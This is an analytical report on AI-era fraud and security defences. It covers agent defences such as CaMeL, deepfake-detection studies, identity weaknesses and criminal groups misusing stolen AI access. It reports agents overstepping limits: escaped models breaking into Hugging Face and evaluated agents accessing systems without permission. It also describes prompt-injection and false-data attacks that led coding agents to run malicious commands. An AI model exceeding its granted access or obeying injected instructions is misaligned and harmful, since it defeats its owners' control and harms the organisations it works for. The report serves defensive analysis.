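CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, divides an agent's work between two models. The first receives the user's request and selects which tools to use, without reading outside content. Any information it needs from that content is extracted by the second model, which can't use tools. If the user asks the agent to send a report to the address in a colleague's e-mail, an instruction in that e-mail to forward the whole inbox has no effect, because the model that reads it can't forward anything.

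The attacker might still get the reading model to extract the wrong address. CaMeL therefore labels each piece of data with its origin and applies rules about what the agent may do with it. Without these labels, 25.0% of the false-data attacks worked. Strict tracking stopped them all, but the agent then failed at nearly two-thirds of its ordinary tasks. Choi and colleagues had also extended the rules to cover the agent's final answer, which may have contributed to these failures. In CaMeL's normal mode, 23.1% of attacks still worked because a programming error lost some of the labels.

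Limiting access stops fewer attacks but interferes much less with the agent's work. The access rules in the table stopped more than half of the attacks that would otherwise have worked, and the agent completed nearly as many tasks as before. Attaching unpredictable labels to trusted data fields, so that an attacker can't easily imitate them, had a similar effect, reducing successful attacks to 28.7% and keeping task completion at 83.3%.

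For most companies, access rules are probably a better starting point than strict separation, and they also limit the damage when an attack gets through. Strict separation makes more sense for a narrow job with valuable access, such as approving payments.

#### Asking the user

Stating limits clearly takes even less effort. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian gave agents e-mail threads that mixed an authorised request with one the user had not approved. GPT-5.2 carried out the unapproved request in 65% of cases, but in only 12% after the user had stated that external messages needed approval. For GPT-5.4 the rate fell from 34% to zero. No attacker was trying to get around the rule in this test, so it mainly shows that agents make avoidable mistakes when users delegate tasks vaguely.

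Asking users to approve an action helps only if they have reliable information about it. The coding agents that Choi and colleagues attacked asked for permission before running commands, but based their explanations on the false information they had just accepted, so a malicious command looked to the user like a maintainer's fix. The action checker had the same weakness, as it referred 14 attacks to a person but gave the right reason for only one. A confirmation screen would be more useful if ordinary software filled in the sender, recipient and amount from its own records rather than from the agent's explanation.

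## Experiments on recognising deepfakes

A person on a fraudulent call and an agent reading a false e-mail both have to judge evidence supplied by the attacker. Researchers have measured how well people and software recognise deepfakes, usually by giving them a mix of real and fake clips and counting the correct answers.

Studies of deepfake recognition often merge the question of whether a recording is artificial with the question of whether the speaker is a particular person. Fraud depends on who the victim believes is calling. An employee who hears the chief executive's voice may wonder whether it is really the chief executive without ever considering that software could be producing it.

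### Is this recording artificial?

The usual baseline is *Human performance in detecting deepfakes* (Diel, Lalgi and colleagues, 2024), a meta-analysis of 56 papers with 86,155 participants. Its preprint, *As good as chance*, gives an average accuracy of 55.5%, where guessing would score 50%. Accuracy was 62% for audio, 57% for video and 53% for images. The preprint concludes that people performed at chance in every medium, since each margin of error included 50%. That conclusion is too strong for audio, where the margin ran from 38% to 83% and came from only eight results, so listeners could have been worse than chance or fairly good.

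Accuracy on fakes alone can also mislead, because somebody who calls everything fake will catch them all. A more informative test is whether people call fakes fake more often than they call real recordings fake. The two rates would be equal for someone who is guessing.

*Eroding Trust in Real Speech* (Müller and Choong, 2026) reports on an online game in which 1,768 people judged whether single clips of speech were real or fake. They identified 71.2% of the fakes, nearly the same share as in a similar game in 2021, but recognised only 64.1% of the real speech, down from 72.7%. Müller and Choong think people have grown more suspicious of all recordings. That is plausible, but the new game took its real speech from different collections, and some of those recordings may have sounded odd. Participants detected 61.3% of the fakes from commercial voice services, which fraudsters can easily use.

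Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2025), in *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones*, found almost the same rate when 300 listeners judged clones from a commercial service. In *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic*, listeners could barely tell clones from real voices, according to the figures in the Live Science article *AI voices are now indistinguishable from real human voices*.

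*DF26* (Shykula, Yermakov and colleagues, 2026) showed silent five-second video clips of people speaking in public to an estimated 118 volunteers, mostly students at technical universities. *Training human super-recognizers’ detection and discrimination of AI-generated faces* (Gray, Davis and colleagues, 2025) used still images to test ordinary people and "super-recognizers", who are exceptionally good at recognising faces.

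| Study | Material | Fakes called fake | Real ones called fake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Müller and Choong | Speech from 138 systems | 71.2% | 35.9% |
| Barrington and colleagues | Commercial voice clones | 60.8% | 32.6% |
| *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic* | Voice clones | 42% | 38% |
| Shykula and colleagues | Video from seven recent generators | 52.6% | 24.0% |
| Gray and colleagues, ordinary people without training | Face images | 31% | More than 31% |

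Volunteers in Shykula and colleagues' study did better than guessing, although the researchers describe their 52.6% as near chance. The volunteers called fake clips fake twice as often as they called real clips fake. They did no better than guessing with one generator, which had started from the first frame of a real video. They called 25.2% of its clips fake, about the same as for real footage. Participants in Gray and colleagues' study did worse than guessing because the synthetic faces looked more real to them than the real ones.

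*Can You Tell It's AI?* (2026) used material closer to actual fraud. In this study, 22 people listened to 16 recordings of scam calls, some read by humans and some by AI. They scored below 50% and showed almost no ability to tell the two apart. The sample is too small for the exact score to mean much, but the result gives no reason to expect that a scam script makes a synthetic voice easier to notice.

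### Is this the person I know?

Barrington and colleagues asked another 304 listeners whether two clips came from the same person, without mentioning AI. The median listener said yes for 83% of pairs containing a clone and its real speaker, 100% of pairs containing two real clips of one speaker, and 11% of pairs containing two different people with similar voices. So listeners often noticed that a clone was artificial when asked about that, but most accepted it as the right person when asked who was speaking.

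The clones were less convincing in *VIPBench* (Tang and Groh, 2026), in which 1,290 listeners made 124,876 judgements about the voices of 100 American public figures. Listeners accepted a clone as the person it imitated in 59% of cases, and mistook one speaker for another in 26%. They matched two genuine recordings of the same person only 69% of the time, so an employee who judged callers this way would turn away the real boss in almost a third of cases. The genuine recordings came from separate interviews and podcasts, which probably explains why they were harder to match than Barrington's. In both studies, listeners accepted a clone roughly five-sixths as often as the real speaker.

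These listeners mostly didn't know the speakers, whereas an employee may have heard the boss every week for years. Tang and Groh cite earlier research in which familiarity made people less likely to mistake two recordings of one speaker for two people. That tolerance helps employees recognise a boss who has a cold, but it may also lead them to accept a clone. *Does Cognitive Load Affect Human Accuracy in Detecting Voice-Based Deepfakes?* (Gohsen, Libera and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which participants heard the cloned voice of a professor they knew. They recognised it as a clone only 37% of the time. They had five possible answers, including "no idea", so this figure can't be compared directly with a 50% chance level. It is still a reason to doubt that knowing someone protects against a copy of their voice.

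### Detection software outside the laboratory

Researchers often score detectors by AUC, the probability that a detector rates a randomly chosen fake as more suspicious than a randomly chosen real item. A perfect detector scores 1, and random guessing scores 0.5. *Deepfake-Eval-2024* (2025) tested freely available detectors on deepfakes that had circulated online in 2024. AUC was on average 50% lower for video, 48% lower for audio and 45% lower for images than on the laboratory collections the developers had used for testing, which is enough to reduce a nearly perfect detector to roughly random guessing.

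Better tuning recovered some of the loss. In *Revisiting Simple Baselines for In-The-Wild Deepfake Detection* (Castaneda, So-Tang and Gurung, 2025), a simple open detector reached 81% accuracy on the same benchmark, 18 points above the score first reported for that method. The best commercial product reached 82%.

Newer fakes have caused the same problem. Shykula and colleagues ran nine detectors on their 2026 videos. The best scored 0.70, and one that had scored 0.94 on an older collection fell to 0.50. The test was hard because all nine had been trained on an older collection of manipulated faces, while the new videos were entirely synthetic. Retraining the best detector on one recent generator's output raised its average from 0.76 to 0.82, but retraining it on a different generator's output lowered the average to 0.72. Buyers therefore need to know what a detector was last trained on,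 and that information goes out of date quickly.

People and software also make different mistakes. The generator whose clips people couldn't tell from real footage was among the easier ones for several detectors. *Human–AI Ensembles Improve Deepfake Detection in Low-to-Medium Quality Videos* (Postiglione, Gortner and Subrahmanian, 2026) compared 200 people with 95 detectors. On home videos filmed with phones, half of which had swapped faces, people were right 78% of the time and the average detector 54%. Most of the people's mistakes were accepting fakes, while most of the software's were flagging real videos.

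Combining the ratings of about six people per video raised accuracy on the home videos to 93%. This suggests that asking a colleague for a second opinion is worthwhile, which a fraudster prevents by demanding secrecy.

Müller and Choong's detector was right 94.5% of the time and easily beat people, which seems to conflict with these results. But it was tested mostly on speech from published research collections, and its training data also included public material. Its score shows how well software can do with familiar kinds of audio, but the audio on a phone call may be different.

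#### What compression does

Telephone and video calls compress the signal, which can remove the small traces that detectors look for. Kim, Park and colleagues (2026) note in *Neural Audio Codec for Robust Audio Deepfake Detection* that researchers usually test voice detectors on uncompressed audio.

The standard measure of a deepfake detector is its equal error rate, which is its error rate when set to miss the same share of fakes as it wrongly flags of real recordings. In *Exposing and Mitigating Neural Codec Vulnerabilities in Audio Deepfake Detection* (2026), heavy compression to 12 kilobits per second raised a detector's error from 0.34% to 7.97% on laboratory speech and from 8.28% to 25.13% on speech recorded outside the laboratory. Compression to 48 kilobits per second made little difference. In *Which Acoustic Features Survive Compression?* (Sukhdeve, Storey and Imtiaz, 2026), telephone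 and platform compression raised the error of a detector using 36 features of the voice from 9.5% to 23.5%. The error of a version using only four features rose from 17.0% to 22.9%, so it was hardly more accurate on compressed audio.

Video detectors also perform worse on heavily compressed footage. *A Controlled, Internally Audited Negative Result* (2026) reproduced three detectors, which lost between 13 and 22 points of AUC (out of 100) when compression went from light to heavy, although the test used an older kind of fake.

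There is not yet good public data on how well commercial products detect deepfakes on telephone calls. The testing company Podonos has made versions of 4,524 clips that imitate landline, mobile and internet calls, but according to *Neural Defend Ranks #1 in Global Audio Deepfake Detection Benchmark* (2026), nobody had published results for them by November.

A live call offers evidence that a recording lacks. *DeepFake Detection in Dyadic Video Calls using Point of Gaze Tracking* used where the caller looked on the screen to detect deepfakes, since people's gaze follows a conversation in ways that a face swap may not reproduce. Its accuracy was about 82%, which is promising for a first attempt but far too low for automatic screening of ordinary calls.

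### Why rare fakes produce so many false alarms

Even a very good detector raises mostly false alarms if nearly all calls are genuine. Suppose a detector catches 95% of fakes and wrongly flags 1% of real calls, and one call in 10,000 is fake. These figures are invented, and the detector is better than most of those above. Among a million calls there would be:

| | Number of calls | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
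| Fake | 100 | 95 |
| Real | 999,900 | 9,999 |

That is about 105 false alarms for each true one, and staff would probably soon start ignoring the alarms. Catching every fake would only reduce the number to 100. At the 23.5% error rate that Sukhdeve and colleagues measured after compression, it would be about 3,000.

Checking fewer calls helps much more. Suppose the company runs the same detector only on calls that ask for an unusual payment, and one in 100 of those is fake. Among 10,000 such calls, the detector would flag 95 fakes and 99 real calls, or about one false alarm for each fake it catches. Staff could reasonably follow up every alert. A detector is therefore more useful as an extra check on risky requests than as a filter on every call, although the company must be able to recognise a risky request.

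The same arithmetic applies to people. Müller and Choong's participants judged 36% of real speech to be fake. That error rate would be unworkable in an office, where employees have to trust nearly every caller to get their work done.

### Training and warnings

Training helps somewhat, but some of the apparent gain comes from making people more suspicious. Gray and colleagues gave participants about five minutes of training that covered flaws such as a single tooth in the middle of the mouth and included feedback on ten practice faces. Ordinary people caught 51% of the synthetic faces with training and 31% without it. The trained group still did no better than chance, because they called about as many real faces fake as synthetic ones. Super-recognizers caught 64% with training and 41% without it, and those with training did better than chance. The training relies on visible flaws, so it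 may become less useful as generators improve.

A trial with 184 participants, *Training humans for synthetic face image detection*, found a smaller benefit. The trained group did 2.79 percentage points better than the control group, but training made people worse at recognising real faces. In Müller and Choong's game, which gave the answer after every clip, accuracy was 67% in the first five rounds and 71% among people who had played more than 15 rounds. Some of that difference may be because the better players kept playing. *Human detection of AI-generated faces and voices is not domain-general* (Ivory, McGettigan and colleagues, 2026) found that skill with one doesn't carry over to the other, so a company can't assume that practice with pictures will help on the telephone.

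General warnings seem to do little to help people spot deepfakes. *Experiment reveals limited ability to spot deepfakes, even with prior warnings* (Hedrih, 2024) describes a British study in which participants had to find the one deepfake among five videos. Only 21.6% chose correctly, compared with the 20% expected from guessing. Among people who simply watched the videos, those who saw only genuine ones were almost as likely to report something odd as those who also saw a deepfake. *Beyond Seeing Is Believing* (2026) cites another experiment in which people did only slightly better than chance even with warnings or rewards.

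These experiments measured only whether people recognised the fake, so they don't show that warnings are useless against fraud. Employees who have been warned that a familiar voice is no longer proof of identity can act on that even if they can't hear the difference between a real voice and a fake.

### The hurried employee

Laboratory results probably overestimate how often an employee would notice a fake on a call. Participants know that some clips are fake, usually about half, and their only task is to spot them. Popular Science's *Deepfake audio already fools people nearly 25 percent of the time* makes this point about an earlier voice study. In a fraud, an earlier message has often led the employee to expect a call from their boss, so the voice only has to fit that expectation.

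Distraction alone may matter less than expected. Gohsen and colleagues had 30 participants judge newsreaders' voices while doing a simple memory task, which generally did not make them less accurate. Participants did better when they watched related news footage at the same time. But a simple memory task is very different from a superior demanding an urgent, secret payment, and the sample was too small to rule out a modest effect.

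Experiments with fake phishing e-mails are better evidence on pressure, because the recipients didn't know they were being tested. *Breaking Bad Email Habits* (2026) reviews several. In one with 7,225 students, 37.3% of recipients clicked when the message threatened their course registration, compared with 13.3% across all the messages. A study of about 62,000 British public employees found that authority and urgency were effective, although employees in a related study said they relied on signs that the sender was genuine. In another experiment with students, however, authority made people less likely to comply. Pressure can work, but its effect depends on who applies it and what they ask for.

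A deepfake can be easier to recognise on a real call than in an experiment. The clips in Barrington and colleagues' study lasted about five seconds on average, and listeners were better at recognising artificial voices in longer clips. An employee can also ask a question, as the Ferrari executive did, or notice that the request is strange. These advantages disappear if the caller posing as the boss claims to be in a hurry and the employee doesn't want to seem difficult.

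None of these experiments put an unsuspecting employee on a live call with a clone of their superior, so they provide no success rate for this kind of fraud. Companies could measure it by adding cloned calls to the phishing tests they already run, provided the impersonated executive agreed and no real money could move.

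## Identity and access weaknesses behind the attacks

Many of the attacks in this reference succeeded because the attacker used someone else's identity or access, such as a chief executive's voice, a developer's access token or an AI agent's permissions. Employees can't reliably recognize a cloned voice, so a company needs another way to decide whose orders to follow. Its software also needs a reliable way to decide whose instructions to carry out.

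### The confused deputy

David C's description of language models draws on the idea of a confused deputy, a program that someone tricks into using its access rights to do something they lack the rights to do themselves. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partner agencies describe a hypothetical agent that installs software updates and can therefore change almost any file on a company's computers. An employee outside the IT group asks it to install a security patch and delete the firewall's logs. The agent does both, because it has permission to delete the logs and nothing in the system checks whether the employee has that permission too.

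The attack on Cline followed this pattern with a real agent, which ran commands on the project's machines for a stranger who had no right to run them. People can be confused deputies too. The Arup employee was authorized to send the money, so the fraudsters only had to convince him that the order was genuine.

Someone who steals a token doesn't have to trick a program into misusing its rights, because the service accepts the token from the thief as it would from the owner. Making tokens expire quickly limits how long a thief can use them, but it doesn't prevent confused deputy attacks, in which the program's own credentials stay valid throughout.

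### How attackers get into cloud services

Google Cloud reports that attackers used identity weaknesses to get in in 83% of the incidents its Mandiant unit handled in major cloud and online software services in the second half of 2025. It gives these shares:

| Way in | Share of cases |
|---|---|
| Compromised third parties that the victim trusted | 21% |
| Stolen credentials | 21% |
| Voice phishing | 17% |
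| E-mail phishing | 12% |
| Malicious insiders | 7% |
| Misconfigured systems | 7% |
| Compromised software packages | 3% |
| Software flaws | 2% |

The first four rows add up to 71%, so Google presumably counts some of the other rows as identity weaknesses too. The category covers very different events. One attacker used access keys that had probably leaked in a 2022 incident at a password manager and still worked in late 2025. Others phoned IT help desks, posed as employees and had those employees' login details reset.

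Figures for Google's own cloud platform seem to show the opposite. Attackers got in through software flaws in 44.5% of incidents and through weak or missing credentials in 27.2%. In the first half of the year, the shares had been 2.9% and 47.1%. Much of the difference from the Mandiant cases is probably due to what the attackers wanted. Google's figures include break-ins by people seeking computing power to mine cryptocurrency, whereas attackers in 73% of the Mandiant cases were after data. Miners can use any badly patched server, but someone stealing a company's customer records often needs an account that can read them.

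The samples may also be small. The percentages for Google's platform are consistent with as few as 34 incidents in the first half of the year and 81 in the second, or with multiples of those numbers. If the samples are that small, one or two widely exploited flaws could account for much of the change.

Neither set of figures measures how many attackers used AI, and both predate the agent attacks of autumn 2026. Britain's NCSC found that those attacks also exploited familiar weaknesses, including exposed passwords and keys.

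### GTG-50014

Anthropic uses the label GTG-50014 for several financially motivated attackers it suspects are affiliates of ShinyHunters, a group known for stealing data and threatening to publish it. The attackers used different tools and methods, but Anthropic concluded they belonged to the same overall operation.

Most of the attackers' intrusions began with a compromised credential, and they gathered credentials in bulk. One French-speaking operator downloaded 1.8 million Android apps to search for keys that developers had left inside, and also collected stolen GitHub access tokens. The operator used these keys and tokens to get into most of the confirmed breaches that Anthropic links to this person, and so probably chose many victims because their credentials were in the collections.

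Another affiliate attacked software providers to reach their customers. After breaking into one provider, it extracted data belonging to about 200 customer organisations. It then took more than 2,100 sets of Microsoft access tokens from more than 40 organisations in about 34 hours. AI agents did nearly all the work. Stolen access tokens can let a thief act as a logged-in user without a password. Anthropic doesn't report how many of the tokens the attacker used, so its figures don't show how many further break-ins followed.

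In another intrusion, an attacker who began with one developer's stolen token had taken over the victim's whole cloud environment about three hours later, which is short enough for an attack to begin and end overnight. Google Cloud describes an earlier case in which attackers used language models to help them get from a developer's computer to the same level of control in under 72 hours, though two cases don't establish a trend.

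In the most serious confirmed theft, a technology provider lost more than a terabyte of data, including hundreds of thousands of national identity numbers and millions of payment-card records. The attackers posted the data on a public website to press for a ransom. In a separate attack on a software vendor, an affiliate took data from thousands of the vendor's customers. The affiliate also claimed to have collected bug bounties (payments for reporting security flaws) of $2,000 and $5,000 from two companies they had broken into and extorted.

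Two other incidents are less certain. At an airline, the attackers reached systems that held tens of millions of passenger records, but Anthropic doesn't say that they copied them all. At an energy company, they claimed they could control the current of electric-car chargers in customers' homes, but extortionists have an obvious reason to exaggerate. Anthropic published some indicators of compromise for the group but named no victims, so outsiders can't check most of the losses.

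### Stolen AI access

A thief can sell a stolen key to an AI service, use it to run attacks at the owner's expense, or use it to conceal their identity, since the provider's logs show the owner's name. GTG-50014's affiliates used one victim's key for about three weeks, during which they compromised a French retail chain and continued to attack a non-profit they had already breached. GTG-50020, the criminal who targeted AI companies, also switched to stolen keys.

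In spring 2026, the French-speaking hacktivist GTG-50029 ran a month-long campaign entirely on stolen keys, rotating between them so that the activity blended in with that of the keys' owners. The attacker targeted European political parties, media, think tanks and their software providers, and got inside at least 14 of the 42 targets that Anthropic tracked.

The attacker stole an estimated 12 to 26 gigabytes of databases, including records of party members and donors and student applications, some from minors. A political campaign platform lost about 140,000 records that included people's political opinions. The attacker combined the stolen material with data from older breaches and published a search service that let anyone look up people linked to the targeted political movement by name.

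The attacker broke into at least four of the victims' websites without valid credentials, using a previously unknown flaw in WordPress, the software that ran the sites. The attacker also used stolen keys to run and disguise the campaign, but better protection of the victims' passwords would not have prevented these break-ins.

#### Fraudulent resellers

A Russian- and Ukrainian-speaking group, GTG-50021, sold customers what it said was cheap access to Claude, but secretly sent their requests to a different model. It also gave them software that stole their Anthropic credentials, and the group sold those credentials to other resellers.

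Anthropic describes a similar scheme in which the malware stayed on the victim's device and collected each new login. Changing a password or cancelling a key didn't help for long, because the malware soon stole the replacement. Anthropic recommends buying AI access only through authorised channels. That advice suits the company commercially, but it is sensible because a reseller that relays a customer's traffic can read everything the customer sends.

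#### What decoys recorded

*Symantec Uncovers AI Agent Hijacking Models for Autonomous Attacks* (Poireault, 2026) describes an agent that the security company Symantec caught with a honeypot, a decoy that imitated an unprotected AI service. The agent was looking for other people's AI models to run on. Its instructions allowed up to 100,000 actions without human approval and listed about 74 tools for tasks such as finding targets, stealing credentials and mining cryptocurrency.

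Symantec captured the agent's full instructions in summer 2026, which is good evidence of what its makers wanted it to do. But the decoy did not run the tools, so the capture doesn't show that the agent ever completed an attack. The decoy received more than 127,000 requests from tens of thousands of addresses, but that figure covers all traffic to the decoy and is not a count of this agent's attacks.

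Another security company, Sekoia, ran a decoy AI server. An attacker stole credentials from it and tried to misuse its agent. Both companies sell protection, and decoys are deliberately easy to find. Their results show that attackers look for exposed AI services, but not how many real ones they have taken over.

For a single attack, using someone else's account may help a criminal more by hiding their identity than by saving them money. The UK AI Security Institute's median run with GPT-6.2 Astra cost only $168 in model usage, which is easily affordable for a criminal expecting a large ransom. Paying from an account in their own name would be riskier, and the provider might ban the account halfway through the attack.

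### Exposed keys and excessive access

NIST's *Back to the Future* describes several habits that make these thefts easier. People give agents their own passwords. Developers give agents long-lived keys, often because that is the quickest way to get a prototype running. They also leave the keys in configuration files and logs. An agent that runs under a user's account can do whatever the user can, and the logs may not show which of them took an action.

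NIST based its description on public comments and discussions with people in the field and gives no counts. The description is therefore good evidence that these habits exist, but it doesn't show how common they are.

GitGuardian found that about half of the secrets stolen in the Nx attack still worked, which comes closer to an audit. The sample covers only people affected by one attack, but it shows that a leaked key often remains valid long enough for someone to use it. GTG-50014's search of 1.8 million apps would be a much larger audit, but Anthropic doesn't report how many of the apps contained working keys.

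Evidence about what agents can access is also limited. The six agencies give as examples a calendar assistant that can read everyone's meetings and an e-mail assistant that can write to any inbox. They also warn about systems that check an agent's permissions only when it starts, since an attacker can exploit an approval that should no longer apply. PromptArmor found that connectors change rapidly, which is another reason to check permissions more than once.

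Udinmwen (2026) reports in *'I leaked secrets'* that a coding assistant repeatedly read entire configuration files over ten sessions and exposed live passwords. TechRadar labelled the article with the name of a product from the security company NordLayer, so the account may be partly promotional. The headline relies on the assistant's "confession", which is weak evidence. The fault is still plausible, because an agent that needs one setting often has access to the whole file.

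### Payments through altered records

In November 2026 India's computer emergency response team, CERT-In, warned of AI-assisted attacks that made companies' own systems pay out money. According to The Hacker News' *AI-Assisted Cyberattacks Trigger Unauthorized Payments at Indian Banks and Fintech Firms* (2026), the attackers altered business records or approval relationships and then used the normal payment process. The victims included financial firms, and IANS's *CERT-In warns of AI-driven cyberattacks targeting payment systems across sectors* (2026) reports that the attacks had spread to technology companies that support government-linked payments and payouts to vendors.

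Suppose a company pays a supplier every month and an attacker changes the supplier's bank account in the company's records. The invoice is genuine, the right manager approves it, and the system sends the money to the attacker. The payment system is a confused deputy, a program tricked into misusing its authority, so the attacker doesn't need to imitate anyone's voice. CERT-In found that attackers had exploited gaps in independent verification, account reconciliation and the review of changes to records.

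CERT-In did not say how much money was lost or who took it. The Indian Cybercrime Coordination Centre reported unauthorised transactions of several crore rupees (one crore is ten million rupees, roughly US$100,000) in attacks on banks and other financial companies. These may not be the same incidents, because the centre described attacks through payment interfaces, while CERT-In's advisory was about attackers who avoided exploiting them directly.

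The role of AI in the altered records is also unclear. CERT-In detected agentic offensive frameworks, but that was in a separate investigation covering several sectors. It also reported that agentic tools had cut the time from entry to final impact in a financial campaign from days to a few hours. At that speed, a weekly review of accounts is much less useful, since the money may be gone on the first day.

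### Matching remedies to weaknesses

The remedies are mostly old, and the evidence for them is uneven:

| Weakness | Remedy | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| People can give away passwords and login codes | Phishing-resistant login | Clear technical reason to expect a benefit; Google recommends it but doesn't measure its effect |
| Stolen keys keep working | Short-lived keys | Cases in which old keys still worked |
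| Agents have broad access or use a person's account | Separate identities and least privilege | Controlled tests of access rules, but not of separate identities |
| Employees obey an imitated superior | Confirmation through a second channel | A few frauds that such checks stopped or could have stopped |
| Systems pay according to altered records | Independent review of changes | CERT-In found gaps in these checks in the cases it described |

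#### Phishing-resistant login

Passkeys and physical security keys work only with the real website's address. An employee fooled by a fake login page has no reusable code to type into it. This is a much stronger defence than asking people to spot fake pages, but it protects only the login.

Phishing and stolen credentials together accounted for 50% of Mandiant's cases, so better login methods could have prevented at most about half. The real share would be lower because some victims of voice phishing authorised a tool that gave the attacker access, and some stolen credentials belonged to software, which doesn't log in with a passkey. The 2,100 token sets that GTG-50014 took would also have been useful to a thief however their owners had logged in.

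Help desks need protection too, because an impostor may ask them to replace an employee's login method. Google Cloud suggests confirming the employee's identity on a video call or getting a manager's approval. Fraudsters have already used deepfakes on video calls, so the manager's approval is the better choice, provided the help desk contacts the manager through a known channel.

#### Short-lived keys

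If keys had expired after a day, the attacker who used a key from 2022 would have found that it no longer worked. Daily expiry helps less against a fast attacker. If someone steals a 24-hour key at a random point in its life and needs three hours to take over a cloud environment, the key will last long enough in 21 out of 24 cases. A one-hour key would never last long enough, unless the attacker could renew it or use it to create another credential. GTG-50014's affiliates did create new credentials to keep their access after victims replaced the old ones, so a company also has to restrict who can create them.

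NIST points out that many tokens work for anyone who has a copy. Newer methods also require the user to prove possession of a secret key each time, so a copied token is useless by itself. This would make many thefts of tokens from files and logs harmless, but it would not stop an attacker who controls the computer where both the token and the key are stored.

#### Separate identities and least privilege

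The six agencies recommend giving every agent its own identity and keys, listing it in a register, and refusing access to unlisted agents. The company can then see which agent acted and switch it off without locking out an employee. They also recommend checking permissions at each request and withdrawing extra rights as soon as a task is finished. These measures are sensible, but the agencies support them with invented scenarios rather than measured results.

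The best measurements come from tests by Choi and colleagues, in which access rules more than halved the success rate of false-data attacks. That supports least privilege. A separate name in the logs wouldn't have stopped any of those attacks, but it mainly helps people find out afterwards what happened.

Least privilege is harder to apply to an agent than to an ordinary program. The NIST draft *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) asks how to set an agent's minimum access when nobody can fully predict what it will need to do. It also raises the problem that an employee may be allowed to see each of several documents but not the conclusion an agent could draw from all of them.

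These questions are still open. Galluzzo (2026) reports in *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* that the draft received more than 600 formal responses. NCCoE's project page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, lists the NIST project as still seeking comments, and its planned practical guide hasn't appeared. Meanwhile, the six agencies advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk tasks that don't involve sensitive information. Many companies will find that hard to follow, because an agent that can read e-mail already handles sensitive information.

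#### Checking payments

The Arup fraud and the stopped transfer in New York suggest that calling a known number or having a second department check the request can expose a false order. Such cases don't show how often these checks work, because companies that caught a false request may never have reported it.

The Indian attacks show that the source of the number matters as well. If an attacker has altered a supplier's records, the telephone number in them may be false too, and an employee who calls it will reach the attacker. The company needs a copy of the contact details that the attacker can't change. It should also check whenever a supplier's bank details change, not only when a payment looks unusual, because a regular invoice for the usual amount won't attract attention.

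### What access controls can't stop

Access controls can't stop an agent from misusing access it needs for its job. An agent that handles refunds must be able to issue them, so an attacker who deceives it can get one without stealing credentials. Requiring human approval can help, but NIST warns that people who receive too many requests start approving them automatically. The six agencies want the system's designers, not the agent, to decide which actions need approval. A company can then reserve human review for actions that are costly or hard to reverse.

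An agent may also go beyond the access its owner intended. NIST warns that even a tightly restricted agent might exploit a software flaw or use a forgotten credential to reach its goal. Agents have exceeded their intended access outside criminal attacks, as when OpenAI's escaped models broke into Hugging Face. According to The Hacker News, CERT-In also reported that AI agents under research and evaluation had exceeded their authority and accessed systems without permission. Least privilege therefore depends on the security of everything around the agent, including forgotten credentials.

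A company can limit how much money it loses through a payment agent. If a refund agent can issue at most 50 refunds a day, each no more than $200, an attacker who deceives it every time can take at most $10,000 a day. The damage from an agent that reads confidential mail is much harder to limit, because a single leaked message may cause all of it.
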